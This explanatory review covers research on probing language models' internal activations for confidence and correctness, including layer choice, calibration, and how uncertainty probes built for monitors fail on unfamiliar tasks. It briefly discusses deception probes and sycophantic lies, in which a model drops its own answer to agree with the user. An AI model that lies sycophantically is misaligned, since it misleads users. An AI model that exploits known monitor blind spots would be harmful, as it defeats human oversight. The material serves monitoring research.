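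They used logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. When there are two possible answers, A and B, the relevant quantity is

logit difference = logit of A − logit of B

The sign of the difference between the two answers' logits gives the model's choice, and its size serves as the confidence. In one task, a model looked at two patches of visual noise and chose the one with higher contrast. The same image always produces the same logits, so the researchers introduced variation by changing irrelevant details of the patches while keeping the difference in contrast fixed. Among images of equal difficulty, answers with a larger logit difference should then be right more often.

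Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B passed both tests on contrast, size and shape. On the contrast task, the logit difference rose steeply with the strength of the evidence when the answer was right and fell gently when it was wrong. The pattern also appeared when the task was to pick the more populous of two cities, although the model was right only 61.8 per cent of the time. Two smaller Gemma models and Google's Gemini Flash 3 gave similar results on the tasks the researchers analysed, except that Gemma 3 12B's logit difference stayed flat for wrong answers on the contrast task.

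Qwen could also act on this signal, though it set its threshold far too cautiously. Kumaran and colleagues told it to withhold any contrast judgement that had less than a 60 per cent chance of being right. It withheld 87.7 per cent of its judgements, and 91.2 per cent of the withheld ones were correct. The answers it kept were right 99.95 per cent of the time. Its choices closely matched a rule that drops the answers with the smallest logit differences, so it ranked its answers well.

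On harder questions about blurred scenes with many objects, a larger logit difference still went with correct answers, but for wrong answers it no longer fell as the images became clearer. The researchers regard this case as unresolved because nobody knows what evidence the model uses there or how blur affects it. Even from the clean results, we can't tell whether the logit difference reflects a true probability that the answer is correct or just the strength of the evidence, since both would rank the answers in the same order.

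A monitor can therefore get a good confidence signal from the output, without choosing a layer, when the model picks a short answer from a fixed list. This is harder when a model reasons at length, because by the time it answers, the final token's probability is often close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. In Kumaran's comparison, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did in four of the seven reasoning-model cases where both could be measured.

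### Short answers, few models and spare routes

Most of the internal evidence comes from answers a few tokens long, where the answer's last token is obvious. To test longer outputs, Kumaran and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral. Restoring or swapping the newline's vector still changed the model's stated confidence, but ablating it had no effect. The confidence became easier to decode with probes as the reasoning went on, and the last token of the reasoning was about as informative as the newline. The model could evidently get its confidence from that token when the newline was ablated.

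They also found the newline signal in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics problems and multiple-choice exams. They did not test small changes in prompt wording, or instructions to sound more or less certain. All five studies have the same lead author, and most of the researchers involved work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma.

The partial effects in Gemma also suggest that confidence information travels by more than one route. Restoring the newline recovered only a quarter of the lost confidence, and most of the attention blocks left the ratings largely intact. Some of this reflects how narrow each intervention is, but the joint ablation in the error-correction study shows that at least some of the redundancy is real.

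## How the best layer varies between models and measures

In Gemma, a probe read confidence best at about layer 40, but changing the signal had the most effect between layers 21 and 26. These layer numbers don't apply to other models. Even within one model, the best layer for a probe depends on the property it predicts, the token it reads, the type of probe and the score used to compare layers.

Two studies from 2026 probed the same model, Alibaba's 40-layer Qwen3-14B. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) put an instruction such as "answer immediately" or "take your time" before a question and trained probes to identify which instruction the model had received. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) had the model answer questions and trained probes to predict whether the answers were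 right.

| What the probe predicts in Qwen3-14B | Best layer | Depth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the prompt asks for a brief or a thorough answer | 4 | 10% | 0.88 |
| Whether the prompt says the answer will be scored | 6 | 15% | 0.86 |
| Whether the prompt asks for an explanation for an expert or a child | 18 | 45% | 0.83 |
| Whether a factual answer is right | 16 | 40% | 0.79 |
| Whether a mathematical answer is right | 24 | 60% | 0.67 |
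| Whether an answer to a logic question is right | 32 | 80% | 0.80 |

The first three scores are the share of prompts classified correctly and the others are AUROCs, so only the layers can be compared. Even that comparison is rough, because Kale probed only layers 8, 16, 24 and 32 and would have missed a peak at layer 4. Still, it makes sense that a probe can detect an instruction written in the prompt at an earlier layer than the correctness of an answer, which takes more computation to work out.

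Many of these peaks are small. Li and colleagues tested each probe on 80 prompts. For the instruction about scoring, probe accuracy was 0.86 at layer 6 and 0.80 at the last layer, a difference of five prompts.

### The same layer number at different depths

Averaging over five open models, Kale found that confidence was most decodable around layers 16–24 and that calibration was often worse in the last layers. Kale suggests that the location may be largely independent of architecture. But those layers are 50 to 75 per cent of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and only 25 to 38 per cent of the way through Qwen3-32B, which has 64. Kale also compared only four layers, so some agreement between models was likely anyway.

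The decline at the end is clear in Llama-3.1-8B, where layer 32 is the last. On factual questions, its AUROC dropped from 0.79 at layer 16 to 0.66 at layer 32. In Qwen3-32B, layer 32 is halfway through the network, so Kale's figures for that model don't cover its final layers.

The best layer's relative depth also varies between models. The probe for expert or child explanations did best at 45 per cent of the depth of Qwen3-14B and 65 per cent of the depth of the 48-layer Qwen3-30B.

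In some models, no layer stands out, so the best layer means little. Li and colleagues describe flat profiles in the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B, with accuracy mostly between 0.45 and 0.71. Guessing on 80 prompts would usually score between 0.39 and 0.61, and for two of the six properties, even the best layer was within that range. In Qwen3-30B, several properties were almost perfectly decodable at nearly every layer.

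The study also reports an accuracy of 1.00 for all six properties in a 235-billion-parameter model. Every layer score for that model is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that the test set had about seven prompts, so these results deserve much less weight.

### Calibration error

Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from the actual share of right answers. Kale used the common version, expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and computes

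calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − share correct|

Zero is a perfect result on the first measure. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the two can disagree completely. In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers and 50 are right.

| Probe | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 50 answers at 0.95 (40 right) and 50 at 0.05 (10 right) | 0.15 | 0.80 |
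| Scores the same two groups at 0.80 and 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Scores every answer at 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first probe ranks answers as well as the second but is overconfident. The third is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which answers a monitor should flag.

The measures also part in Kale's results for Qwen3-14B, from probes that read the model after it had answered:

| Layer | Factual: calibration error | Factual: AUROC | Logic: calibration error | Logic: AUROC |
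|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 24 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

Of the four layers, layer 8 has the best calibration error but the worst AUROC on factual questions. On logic questions, layer 32 has the worst calibration error but the best AUROC.

Kale chose layers by calibration error on a validation set of about 108 answers. If those answers are spread evenly over ten bins, each holds about 11, and even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an error of roughly 0.1 by chance. A gap of 0.01 between two layers is therefore no reason to prefer one.

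Choosing the location by AUROC and then correcting the scores is usually better. Replacing 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.05 with 0.20 turns the first invented probe into the second, and a builder can estimate such a correction from held-out answers. Such a correction cannot improve the third probe, because that probe does not rank the answers.

Poor calibration may also come from the probe itself. A probe that fits its training sample too closely tends to give scores too near 0 or 1. Kale compared several types of probe on factual answers and found average calibration errors of 0.10 for logistic regression, 0.22 for ridge regression (another linear method) and 0.33 for a small neural network. These differences are larger than those between layers of any one model on the same task.

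### Before and after the answer

A probe's performance also depends on which token it reads. When Kale's probes read the model after it answered instead of before, their average AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.76 on factual questions and from 0.63 to 0.72 on logic. But waiting for the answer takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much compute.

Kale then trained a new predictor on the activity from before the answer, this time to match the probability the later probe would give rather than right/wrong labels. Its AUROC was 0.73 on factual questions and 0.70 on logic, recovering more than half of each gap. So part of the earlier position's apparent weakness came from how the first probe was trained. The later probe's score is easier to learn from than a right/wrong label because it is a graded estimate rather than a record of one outcome.

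### A perfect score after one layer

Li and colleagues treat "computational effort", meaning whether a model answers briefly or thoroughly, as an internal state that regulates the model's reasoning. In Qwen3-30B, the probe for this property had an accuracy of 1.00 at layer 0 (the output of the first layer) and at every later layer they list, so it may just be detecting the words of the prompt.

At layer 0, the probe is very probably detecting words in the prompt rather than a decision by the model about effort. Both prompts in each pair ended with the same question, so the last token started with the same vector in both, and any difference had to come through a single attention step. No earlier layer had combined the tokens into phrases, so that step supplied something like a list of the prompt's words, in which a probe can find "immediately".

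To rule out shortcuts, Li and colleagues tested their probes on factual questions from a benchmark they had not used in training. Accuracy averaged 0.81 across the Qwen models. But they attached the same instructions to the new questions, so a probe that only recognised the wording of those instructions would also have done well. The test does rule out a different shortcut, dependence on the type of question. Probes from layers 0 and 1 transferred less well, and the researchers conclude that early layers hold surface features.

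Control tasks would help to settle this. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced them in 2019 to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the network or the probe's own ability to memorise. For the effort probe, a researcher could write 20 sentences that ask for a brief answer and 20 that ask for a thorough one, and then run several checks:

- Shuffle the 40 sentences into two arbitrary groups and train the same kind of probe to tell the groups apart. If it scores 0.95 on the real grouping and 0.93 on the arbitrary one, it can do nearly as well by memorising sentences.
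- Train on some sentences and test on others that share no important words with them.
- Use the same words to ask for the opposite, as in "My teacher always says 'answer immediately', but please take your time." A probe that looks for "immediately" will get this wrong.
- Train a classifier on word counts alone, as Kumaran and colleagues did in their error-correction study. The probe should clearly beat it.

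A probe that passed all four tests would be detecting the meaning of the instruction. Showing that it detects the model's own effort would require labels based on behaviour, such as how long the model reasons when the prompt gives no instruction about length.

Steering provides some evidence of this kind. Adding the effort direction in Qwen3-30B shortened replies by 28 per cent and raised accuracy on maths problems from 81 to 88 per cent. In Qwen3-14B, steering with a direction for self-assessed capability raised accuracy from 25 to 44 per cent. All four accuracy figures match whole numbers of correct answers out of 16, the number of questions in another of the paper's steering tests. If these tests also had 16 questions, the gains were one question and three questions. Steering with the direction for expert or child explanations had almost no effect, although probes could read it nearly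 perfectly in the larger Qwen models.

### A belief about solvability

Another way to deal with surface cues is to remove them from the data. In *Confidence is Not Competence*, Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether, before starting a problem, models represent whether they will solve it. From 3,000 problems, they removed those with telltale formats such as "true or false", balanced the topics between solved and unsolved problems, and matched prompt lengths, which left 423 solved and 423 unsolved problems.

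Probes predicted success with 70 to 75 per cent accuracy in the mid-to-late layers of three models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 54 per cent a tenth of the way through the prompt to 65 per cent halfway and 74 per cent at the last token. A topic or length detector would have failed on these data, so this result is better evidence of self-assessment than a perfect score on fixed instructions. However, the accuracy could still reflect difficulty that any reader of the problem might notice.

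The researchers then added the probe's direction to the vector at the last prompt token, in the layer where the probe was most accurate. On hard maths problems, the probe's estimate of success rose from 0.04 to 0.97, but the model solved 8.4 per cent of the problems with or without steering. Steering in the opposite direction on problems the model could solve left accuracy at about 91 per cent.

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the model's belief changed but did not affect its work. Their evidence that the belief changed is weak, because they measured the change with the same probe that supplied the steering direction. If a probe's score is w·h + b, adding αw to h raises the score by α(w·w), whatever the rest of the network does with the new vector. The layer may also have been a poor choice, since in Gemma the most readable layer was not the one where steering worked best.

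Accuracy is also a poor measure of the effect of confidence, because being sure of success doesn't supply a missing step in a proof. A solvability signal might instead affect whether a model abstains, asks for help or states high confidence. Still, induced doubt could plausibly have made the model give up on problems it could solve, and it didn't. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of related work, that models often fail to adapt their behaviour even when they carry information that predicts their performance.

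For a monitor, a signal that doesn't affect the solution can still be useful, since predicting failure doesn't require causing it.

### Different signals from the middle and the end

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They added a probe at the end of the network and small sets of trainable weights throughout it. Accuracy here means the probability the original model gave to the right option. The researchers compared it with consistency, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are:

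consistency = 1 − entropy/log(number of options)

Entropy is highest when all the options are equally likely and zero when one option has all the probability. If a model gives 97 per cent to a wrong option and 1 per cent to each of three others, including the right one, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

They then retrained every model with the probe at the middle. The table gives the correlation of the probe's output with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, so a negative number means the probe tracked consistency more closely.

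| Probe position | Science and medical questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| End | −0.12 | +0.27 |
| Middle | −0.13 | +0.02 |

All the probes were trained on the same target, but on science and medical questions they tracked consistency more closely than accuracy. A monitor built on such a probe would tend to pass wrong answers that the model gives consistently. On arithmetic, the end probe tracked accuracy, but most of that advantage disappeared at the middle.

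The network's output probabilities encode consistency, so the end probe might simply have picked it up from them, but the middle probe's results make that unlikely. Yax and colleagues suggest that tracking accuracy may need information available only in later layers. But they retrained the network for each probe position, so the middle probe also had only half as many layers to compute its estimate. Comparing two layers in one unchanged network could give a different result.

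### Concepts that form over a range of layers

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, proposes that a concept becomes readable over one or more stretches of neighbouring layers, or zones, so looking for a single best layer may be a mistake. For each layer, Henry measures separation, roughly the distance between the average vectors for two classes relative to the spread within each class. Each zone surrounds a peak in separation, and the lowest points between peaks mark its boundaries. Across 35 models and seven concepts, separation often peaked at several layers.

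Several peaks would explain why studies that sample different layers disagree. The zones themselves are weaker evidence. The method assigns every layer to a zone and requires no minimum strength, so no result could show that a concept forms outside one. The second version of Henry's paper, from August 2026, retracts some claims made in the first.

A companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), adds that the layer with the greatest separation may not be the one where the concept's direction has settled. Suppose two layers separate right from wrong answers equally well, but the concept's directions at those layers have a cosine similarity of 0.6. A probe trained at the first layer would pick up only 60 per cent of the gap between the classes at the second, while the noise could be just as large. A builder who moves a monitor even a few layers should therefore retrain its probe.

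## Distribution shift: uncertainty probes tested on unfamiliar tasks

Most of the layer comparisons so far tested probes on the kind of question they were trained on, but a monitor in use will also encounter other kinds. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to find out which ones still work on unfamiliar questions. On familiar questions, probes on the middle and last layers performed about equally well. On an unfamiliar task, the middle-layer probes were still somewhat useful, but the last-layer probes were not useful at all. For short answers, however, the probability the model assigned to its own answer outperformed nearly every probe.

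### Five distances from the training data

Their benchmark, ProbeDrift, has six test datasets. Three of them (SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA) call for short answers, about two words on average. The other three call for answers of nearly 40 words: PubMedQA asks biomedical questions, and two collections of news articles ask for summaries. Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B wrote the answers. For each test dataset, the researchers trained probes on five different sets of 1,800 examples. For TriviaQA, the sets were:

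| Setting | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Familiar | 1,800 other TriviaQA questions |
| Leave-one-out | 200 from each of nine other datasets, some with questions and some with texts to summarise |
| One dataset, same task | 1,800 medical questions |
| Several datasets, different task | 600 from each of three summarising datasets |
| One dataset, different task | 1,800 dialogues to summarise |

The main probe, SAPLMA, is a small neural network that reads one layer's vectors, averaged over all the tokens in the answer. It is trained to predict a graded score of how consistent the answer is with a reference answer, instead of a right/wrong label. A separate language model, AlignScore, produces this score.

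### The prediction-rejection ratio

AUROC requires every answer to be either right or wrong, so Stacey and colleagues used a measure that also accepts graded scores. Discard the answers one at a time, starting with the one the probe trusts least, and each time compute the average correctness of those that remain. If the probe is good, the bad answers go first and the average rises quickly. The area under this curve (AUC) goes into the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR:

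PRR = (AUC of the probe − AUC of a random order) / (AUC of a perfect order − AUC of a random order)

A perfect ordering gives 1 and a random one gives 0. A negative value means the probe tends to assign higher confidence to the worse answers.

Suppose a model gives four answers, two right and two wrong, and the probe ranks them from least to most trusted as wrong, right, wrong, right. The area is the average of the four points.

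| Answers kept | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect order | 0.500 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.792 |
| Probe's order | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Random order | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The PRR is (0.667 − 0.500)/(0.792 − 0.500), or 0.57. The same ranking has an AUROC of 0.75, so PRR looks lower than AUROC for rankings of similar quality.

### The middle layer and the last layer

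To compare layers, Stacey and colleagues used SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA and averaged over both models.

| Layer the probe reads | Familiar | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Last | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |

The gap is 0.06 on familiar data and 0.30 on a different task, so someone who tested only on familiar data might not think the choice important.

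These scores come from a single training run per probe, and results vary between runs. When the researchers trained the middle-layer probes for Llama with five random seeds, the average score on a different task dropped from 0.30 to 0.22. For the last layer, they report this check only for SciQ, where the score rose from −0.33 to −0.02. With both corrections, the table's 0.25 would become about 0.21 and its −0.05 would become about 0. The gap is therefore probably closer to 0.2 than 0.3, and the last-layer probe is better described as useless on a new task than as misleading.

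The researchers also traced the curve through the layers of six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The averages are:

| Layer the probe reads | Familiar | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 before the middle | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 8 before | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 4 before | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 4 after | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 8 after | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
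| 12 after | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Last | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

From four layers before the middle to the end of the network, the average score on familiar tasks varies by at most 0.04, while the average score on a different task rises and then falls to a quarter of its peak. The best layer for a different task also varied between models. It was the exact middle in only three of the six, four layers later in Gemma, and eight layers later in Falcon-7B and Qwen-2.5-3B. In Qwen, a probe at the middle layer scored 0.03, and one eight layers later scored 0.20. The middle layer is therefore a reasonable first guess, but a builder should check it on a task the probe wasn't trained on.

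A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. *Rift* (2026) reports a deception probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The probe was trained on lies about geography and tested on lies about science. Its AUROC was 1.000 at intermediate depths and lowest in the last layer, at 0.965. This is weak support because the difference is small and the lies about both subjects had a similar surface form, which the probe may have learned instead of deception.

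More training data didn't remove the last layer's disadvantage. With four times as many examples, Llama's middle layer scored 0.32 on a different task and its last layer 0.09. More elaborate probes didn't help much either. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the middle layer by gradient descent (many small adjustments), it scored 0.26, about the same as the neural network probe. When they solved for the best-fitting weights directly, it scored only 0.05. This is presumably because Llama's vectors have 4,096 numbers and the probe had only 1,800 examples, so an exact solution can fit the noise in the training data.

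### Averaging over the answer

Which tokens the probe reads matters almost as much as the layer.

| Tokens the probe reads | Familiar | Different task |
|---|---|---|
| All answer tokens, averaged | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Last answer token | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| A random answer token | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Last token before the answer | 0.46 | 0.07 |

On familiar data, a probe that reads the last answer token does as well as one that averages over tokens and far better than one that reads a random token, but on a different task it does worse than the random-token probe. Across the six models, averaging scored 0.20 on a different task, compared with 0.08 for the last answer token. Averaging did better in every model, though by only 0.01 in Falcon. This advantage did not appear in the milder leave-one-out test, where both methods scored 0.27.

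Averaging over neurons hid the confidence signal in the monkey recordings, but averaging over tokens merges only the positions. The numbers in the vector stay separate, so a probe can still weight each one differently. Nobody has tested why averaging over tokens helps on new tasks. One possibility is that the last token holds more information about how the text should continue, which depends on the task.

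### A baseline that needs no training

The simplest competitor multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If a model gave its two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the answer scores 0.72. This score has no training data, so it is the same in all five settings. On the three short-answer datasets, it did very well:

| | Familiar | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
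|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, middle-layer probe | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Llama, last-layer probe | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Llama, token probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, middle-layer probe | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Gemma, last-layer probe | 0.56 | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Gemma, token probability | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

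Stacey and colleagues compared eleven probe-based methods with this baseline in four unfamiliar settings on two models, for a total of 88 comparisons. A probe-based method beat the baseline in one of them, by 0.59 to 0.57, and that method was a hybrid that already includes the token probability.

The table also shows that the five settings do not rank neatly by distance from the test task. For both models, the middle-layer probe did better after training on three summarising datasets than after training on one set of medical questions, although the medical questions are nominally the same task as the test. The variety of the training data may matter as much as its distance from the test. The researchers acknowledge that the training sets differ in variety, and that a new task usually brings a new subject and difficulty, with changes in answer length too.

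They then built a hybrid that gives its probe less weight when an answer looks less familiar. For each new answer, it finds R, the share of training examples that lie closer to the centre of the training data than the answer does. The token probability gets a weight of R + 0.5, up to a maximum of 1, and the probe gets the rest. When R is 0.2, the token probability gets 70 per cent of the weight and the probe gets 30 per cent, and once R reaches 0.5 the probe gets none.

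On short answers from Llama, this hybrid scored 0.66 on familiar data, better than either of its parts, and 0.61 in the leave-one-out setting. In the other three settings it scored 0.57, the same as the token probability alone, so its robustness on a new task comes from switching the probe off. The hybrid also ranks each answer against the whole test set, so a monitor that judges answers as they arrive would need to rank them against stored examples instead.

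### Long answers and the choice of marker

On the three long-answer datasets, the middle-layer probe scored 0.32 on familiar data in both models and between −0.05 and 0.12 everywhere else. Token probability also did poorly, scoring −0.01 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma. A long answer can be worded in many ways, so a low probability may reflect only an unusual choice of words.

The marking may explain some of this failure. Stacey and colleagues repeated the PubMedQA experiment on Llama, using marks from OpenAI's GPT-5 instead of AlignScore to train and test the probe.

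| Marks used in training | Marks used in testing | Familiar | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

When GPT-5 graded all the answers, the probe's score on a different task was two thirds of its score on the familiar one. Measured against AlignScore's grades, the same probe did worse than guessing even on familiar questions. The two graders evidently apply different criteria. For example, some of Llama's PubMedQA answers are just "yes" or "no", and AlignScore gives these low grades.

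To test which marker was more reliable, one of the researchers compared pairs of answers without seeing the scores. On SciQ, both markers agreed closely with the researcher's preferences (0.84 for AlignScore and 0.80 for GPT-5, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is none). On one of the news datasets, agreement dropped to 0.32 and 0.52. These figures are rough because they come from one judge and 50 pairs per dataset, and the check didn't include PubMedQA. Still, they suggest that nobody yet has a reliable way to mark long answers automatically, which limits how trustworthy a probe trained on automatic marks can be.

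### What changes when the task changes

Stacey and colleagues tested whether the model's activity still contains information about correctness on tasks where a probe fails. They fitted a heavily simplified linear probe to Llama's layer 16, separately for each dataset. On PubMedQA, the new probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.35 with AlignScore's marks, while probes from the leave-one-out and different-task settings had correlations of −0.07 and −0.09 on the same answers. So the information was still there, but the weights learned from other datasets did not extract it.

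Suppose, to simplify, that the vector has two numbers. On trivia questions, the first number is high when the answer is right, and the second varies at random. On summaries, the two numbers swap roles. A probe trained on trivia learns the weights (1, 0) and does no better than chance on summaries, because the relation between activity and correctness has changed. A probe trained on summaries learns (0, 1) and works well on them.

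Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that truth probes for different tasks mostly point in quite different directions, with cosine similarities below 0.5, and transfer only where the directions line up. Poulis and colleagues found that probes can transfer poorly even within a single subject. They trained a probe at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country. On similar statements about five cities, which require actual counting, its AUROC was 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city statements.

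A fresh probe can succeed without reading the model's own assessment of its answer, by using a cue that predicts correctness only in that dataset, such as the answer's length. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to make such cues useless. They showed three small models each answer twice, once followed by the word "True" and once by "False", and trained the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. Each answer therefore appears once with each label, so its length alone can't predict the label.

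The researchers trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other sets of factual questions. The table gives AUROCs for small neural probes.

| Model and type of label | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, right/wrong | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, word accurate or not | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, right/wrong | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, word accurate or not | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
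| Qwen-2.5-3B, right/wrong | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, word accurate or not | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

In Gemma and Llama, probes trained with the new labels did slightly worse on familiar questions and better on unfamiliar ones, as expected if the ordinary probe relied on cues specific to TriviaQA. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, since one reads the added word and the other reads the end of the answer. Bhandari and colleagues point out that this difference in position could account for some of the gain.

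They also found that neural probes beat linear ones in five of six transfer tests, whereas a well-trained linear probe was competitive in ProbeDrift. The labels may explain the difference. The word counts as accurate when the answer is right and the word is "True", or when the answer is wrong and the word is "False". No linear probe can compute that from the two facts alone, as in the earlier example of two numbers with matching signs. The neural probes' advantage may therefore come from how the task was posed, a possibility the researchers raise themselves.

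Some directions work across tasks, even when training on one task fails to find them. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained linear probes on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, using five kinds of true and false statement, including scientific facts, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. The probes transferred well among these kinds, but nearly all failed (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. One linear probe trained on every kind at once did well on all of them.

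Ying and colleagues used a probe's similarity to one trained on the new task to predict, almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), how well it would transfer. Their similarity measure gives more weight to directions in which the new data vary more. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data, so the close fit is less surprising than it looks. It also requires labelled examples of the new task, and a builder who has those can test the old probe on them directly.

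### Explanations for the middle layers' advantage

The early-layer probes failed on negated sentences because the model had not yet separated truth from wording, an explanation that Poulis and colleagues tested. They measured how much of the difference between true and false statements lay along a direction that reverses when a sentence contains "not", and how much lay along one that doesn't. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the shares were about 0.38 and 0.1. They were equal at layer 12, and by the middle layers the direction that doesn't reverse had the larger share.

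The same study doesn't show a matching decline in later layers. On simple factual statements, the truth directions in the late layers were more alike than those in the early ones, and at layer 25 of 32 a probe trained on plain statements still worked on negated ones. The late-layer problem in ProbeDrift may require larger task changes than these.

The usual explanation for poor transfer from the late layers is that they specialise in producing the output, so a probe there would pick up features that predict correctness only in combination with a certain kind of output. This is plausible, but ProbeDrift didn't test it. One could test it directly by removing from the last layer whatever the model uses to choose its next token, then checking whether the probe transfers better.

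The best evidence that distribution shift is involved comes from image models. In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) studied a 12-layer transformer with 86 million parameters, trained to classify images from a large photo collection. They fitted linear probes to every layer on 11 other image datasets. Accuracy rose with depth on photos of flowers, but on heavily noisy images it peaked at an intermediate layer and then dropped.

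The researchers then trained the model further on each dataset, so that the images were no longer unfamiliar to it. After this training, the last layer was the best one to read, even for the noisy images, so the decline in the final layers is not a fixed property of the architecture. The claim that late layers specialise is again the researchers' interpretation. They also had no direct measure of how unfamiliar each dataset was, and instead ranked the datasets by the model's accuracy after further training, which also depends on how hard the images are.

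This shift differs from the one in ProbeDrift, where the probe was tested on answers unlike those it was trained on. Here, each probe was trained and tested on the same dataset, so the data were unfamiliar only to the model. In the image model, correct classes became harder to read in the last layers, even for a newly trained probe. In the language models, a newly trained probe on the last layer did nearly as well as one on the middle layer. The two studies therefore agree on where to look, but the causes may be different.

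Odonnat and colleagues also compared places within a layer. The feed-forward step expands a token's 768 numbers to 3,072, passes them through a non-linear function and compresses them back to 768. The table gives the percentage accuracy for each place at its best layer.

| Place the probe reads | Flowers | Small photos | Same photos with speckle noise | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer output (the residual stream) | 96.6 | 92.1 | 59.8 | 33.0 |
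| After expansion | 96.4 | 92.3 | 59.9 | 31.1 |
| After the non-linear function | 91.6 | 85.3 | 63.4 | 34.9 |
| After compression | 95.2 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 28.5 |

The output of the non-linear function was the best place to probe on seven of the 11 datasets, including all five with added noise or other distortions. On the more familiar images it was clearly worse than the layer output, and its accuracy fell sharply in the last layers. The researchers suggest that the larger number of dimensions helps to separate features, but that can't be the whole reason, because the vector before the function has just as many dimensions and had no such advantage. When the shift is unknown, they recommend the rescaled vector that enters the feed-forward step as a safer choice. ProbeDrift didn't make this comparison for language models, so it is unclear whether monitors there could benefit from probing the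 function's output.

### Do the places a model uses hold up better?

None of these layer comparisons established which layers the models use, so they don't test the earlier suggestion that a signal is more robust if the model uses it. To test that, researchers would have to intervene on the network to find one location where the model uses the signal and another where the signal can be decoded but the model doesn't use it. They would then train a probe at each location and test both probes on the same unfamiliar data. No published study appears to have done this.

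Several papers come close to comparing locations under distribution shift. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) compares where a model's estimate of its conversation partner's expertise is easiest to decode with where it affects the output. The estimate was easiest to decode at layer 8, where changing it did nothing, and it began to affect the output only near layer 36. The comparison did not include a shift in the data. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) sets out a method that includes patching, causal tests of individual features, three distribution shifts and an evaluation as a monitor, but it uses these as successive stages rather than to compare locations.

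Ying and colleagues compared directions instead of locations. They steered Llama-3.1-8B with one truth direction that works across domains and with 14 that work in only one domain. They then measured the odds the model assigned to right answers over wrong ones on 1,024 factual questions. On average, the narrow directions raised the odds of the right answer by about 5 per cent, and the general one lowered them by about 7 per cent. The directions that transfer best may therefore be ones the model doesn't use to answer truthfully. But the effects are small, and the general direction mixed facts with sycophancy, which put it at a disadvantage on a test of facts alone.

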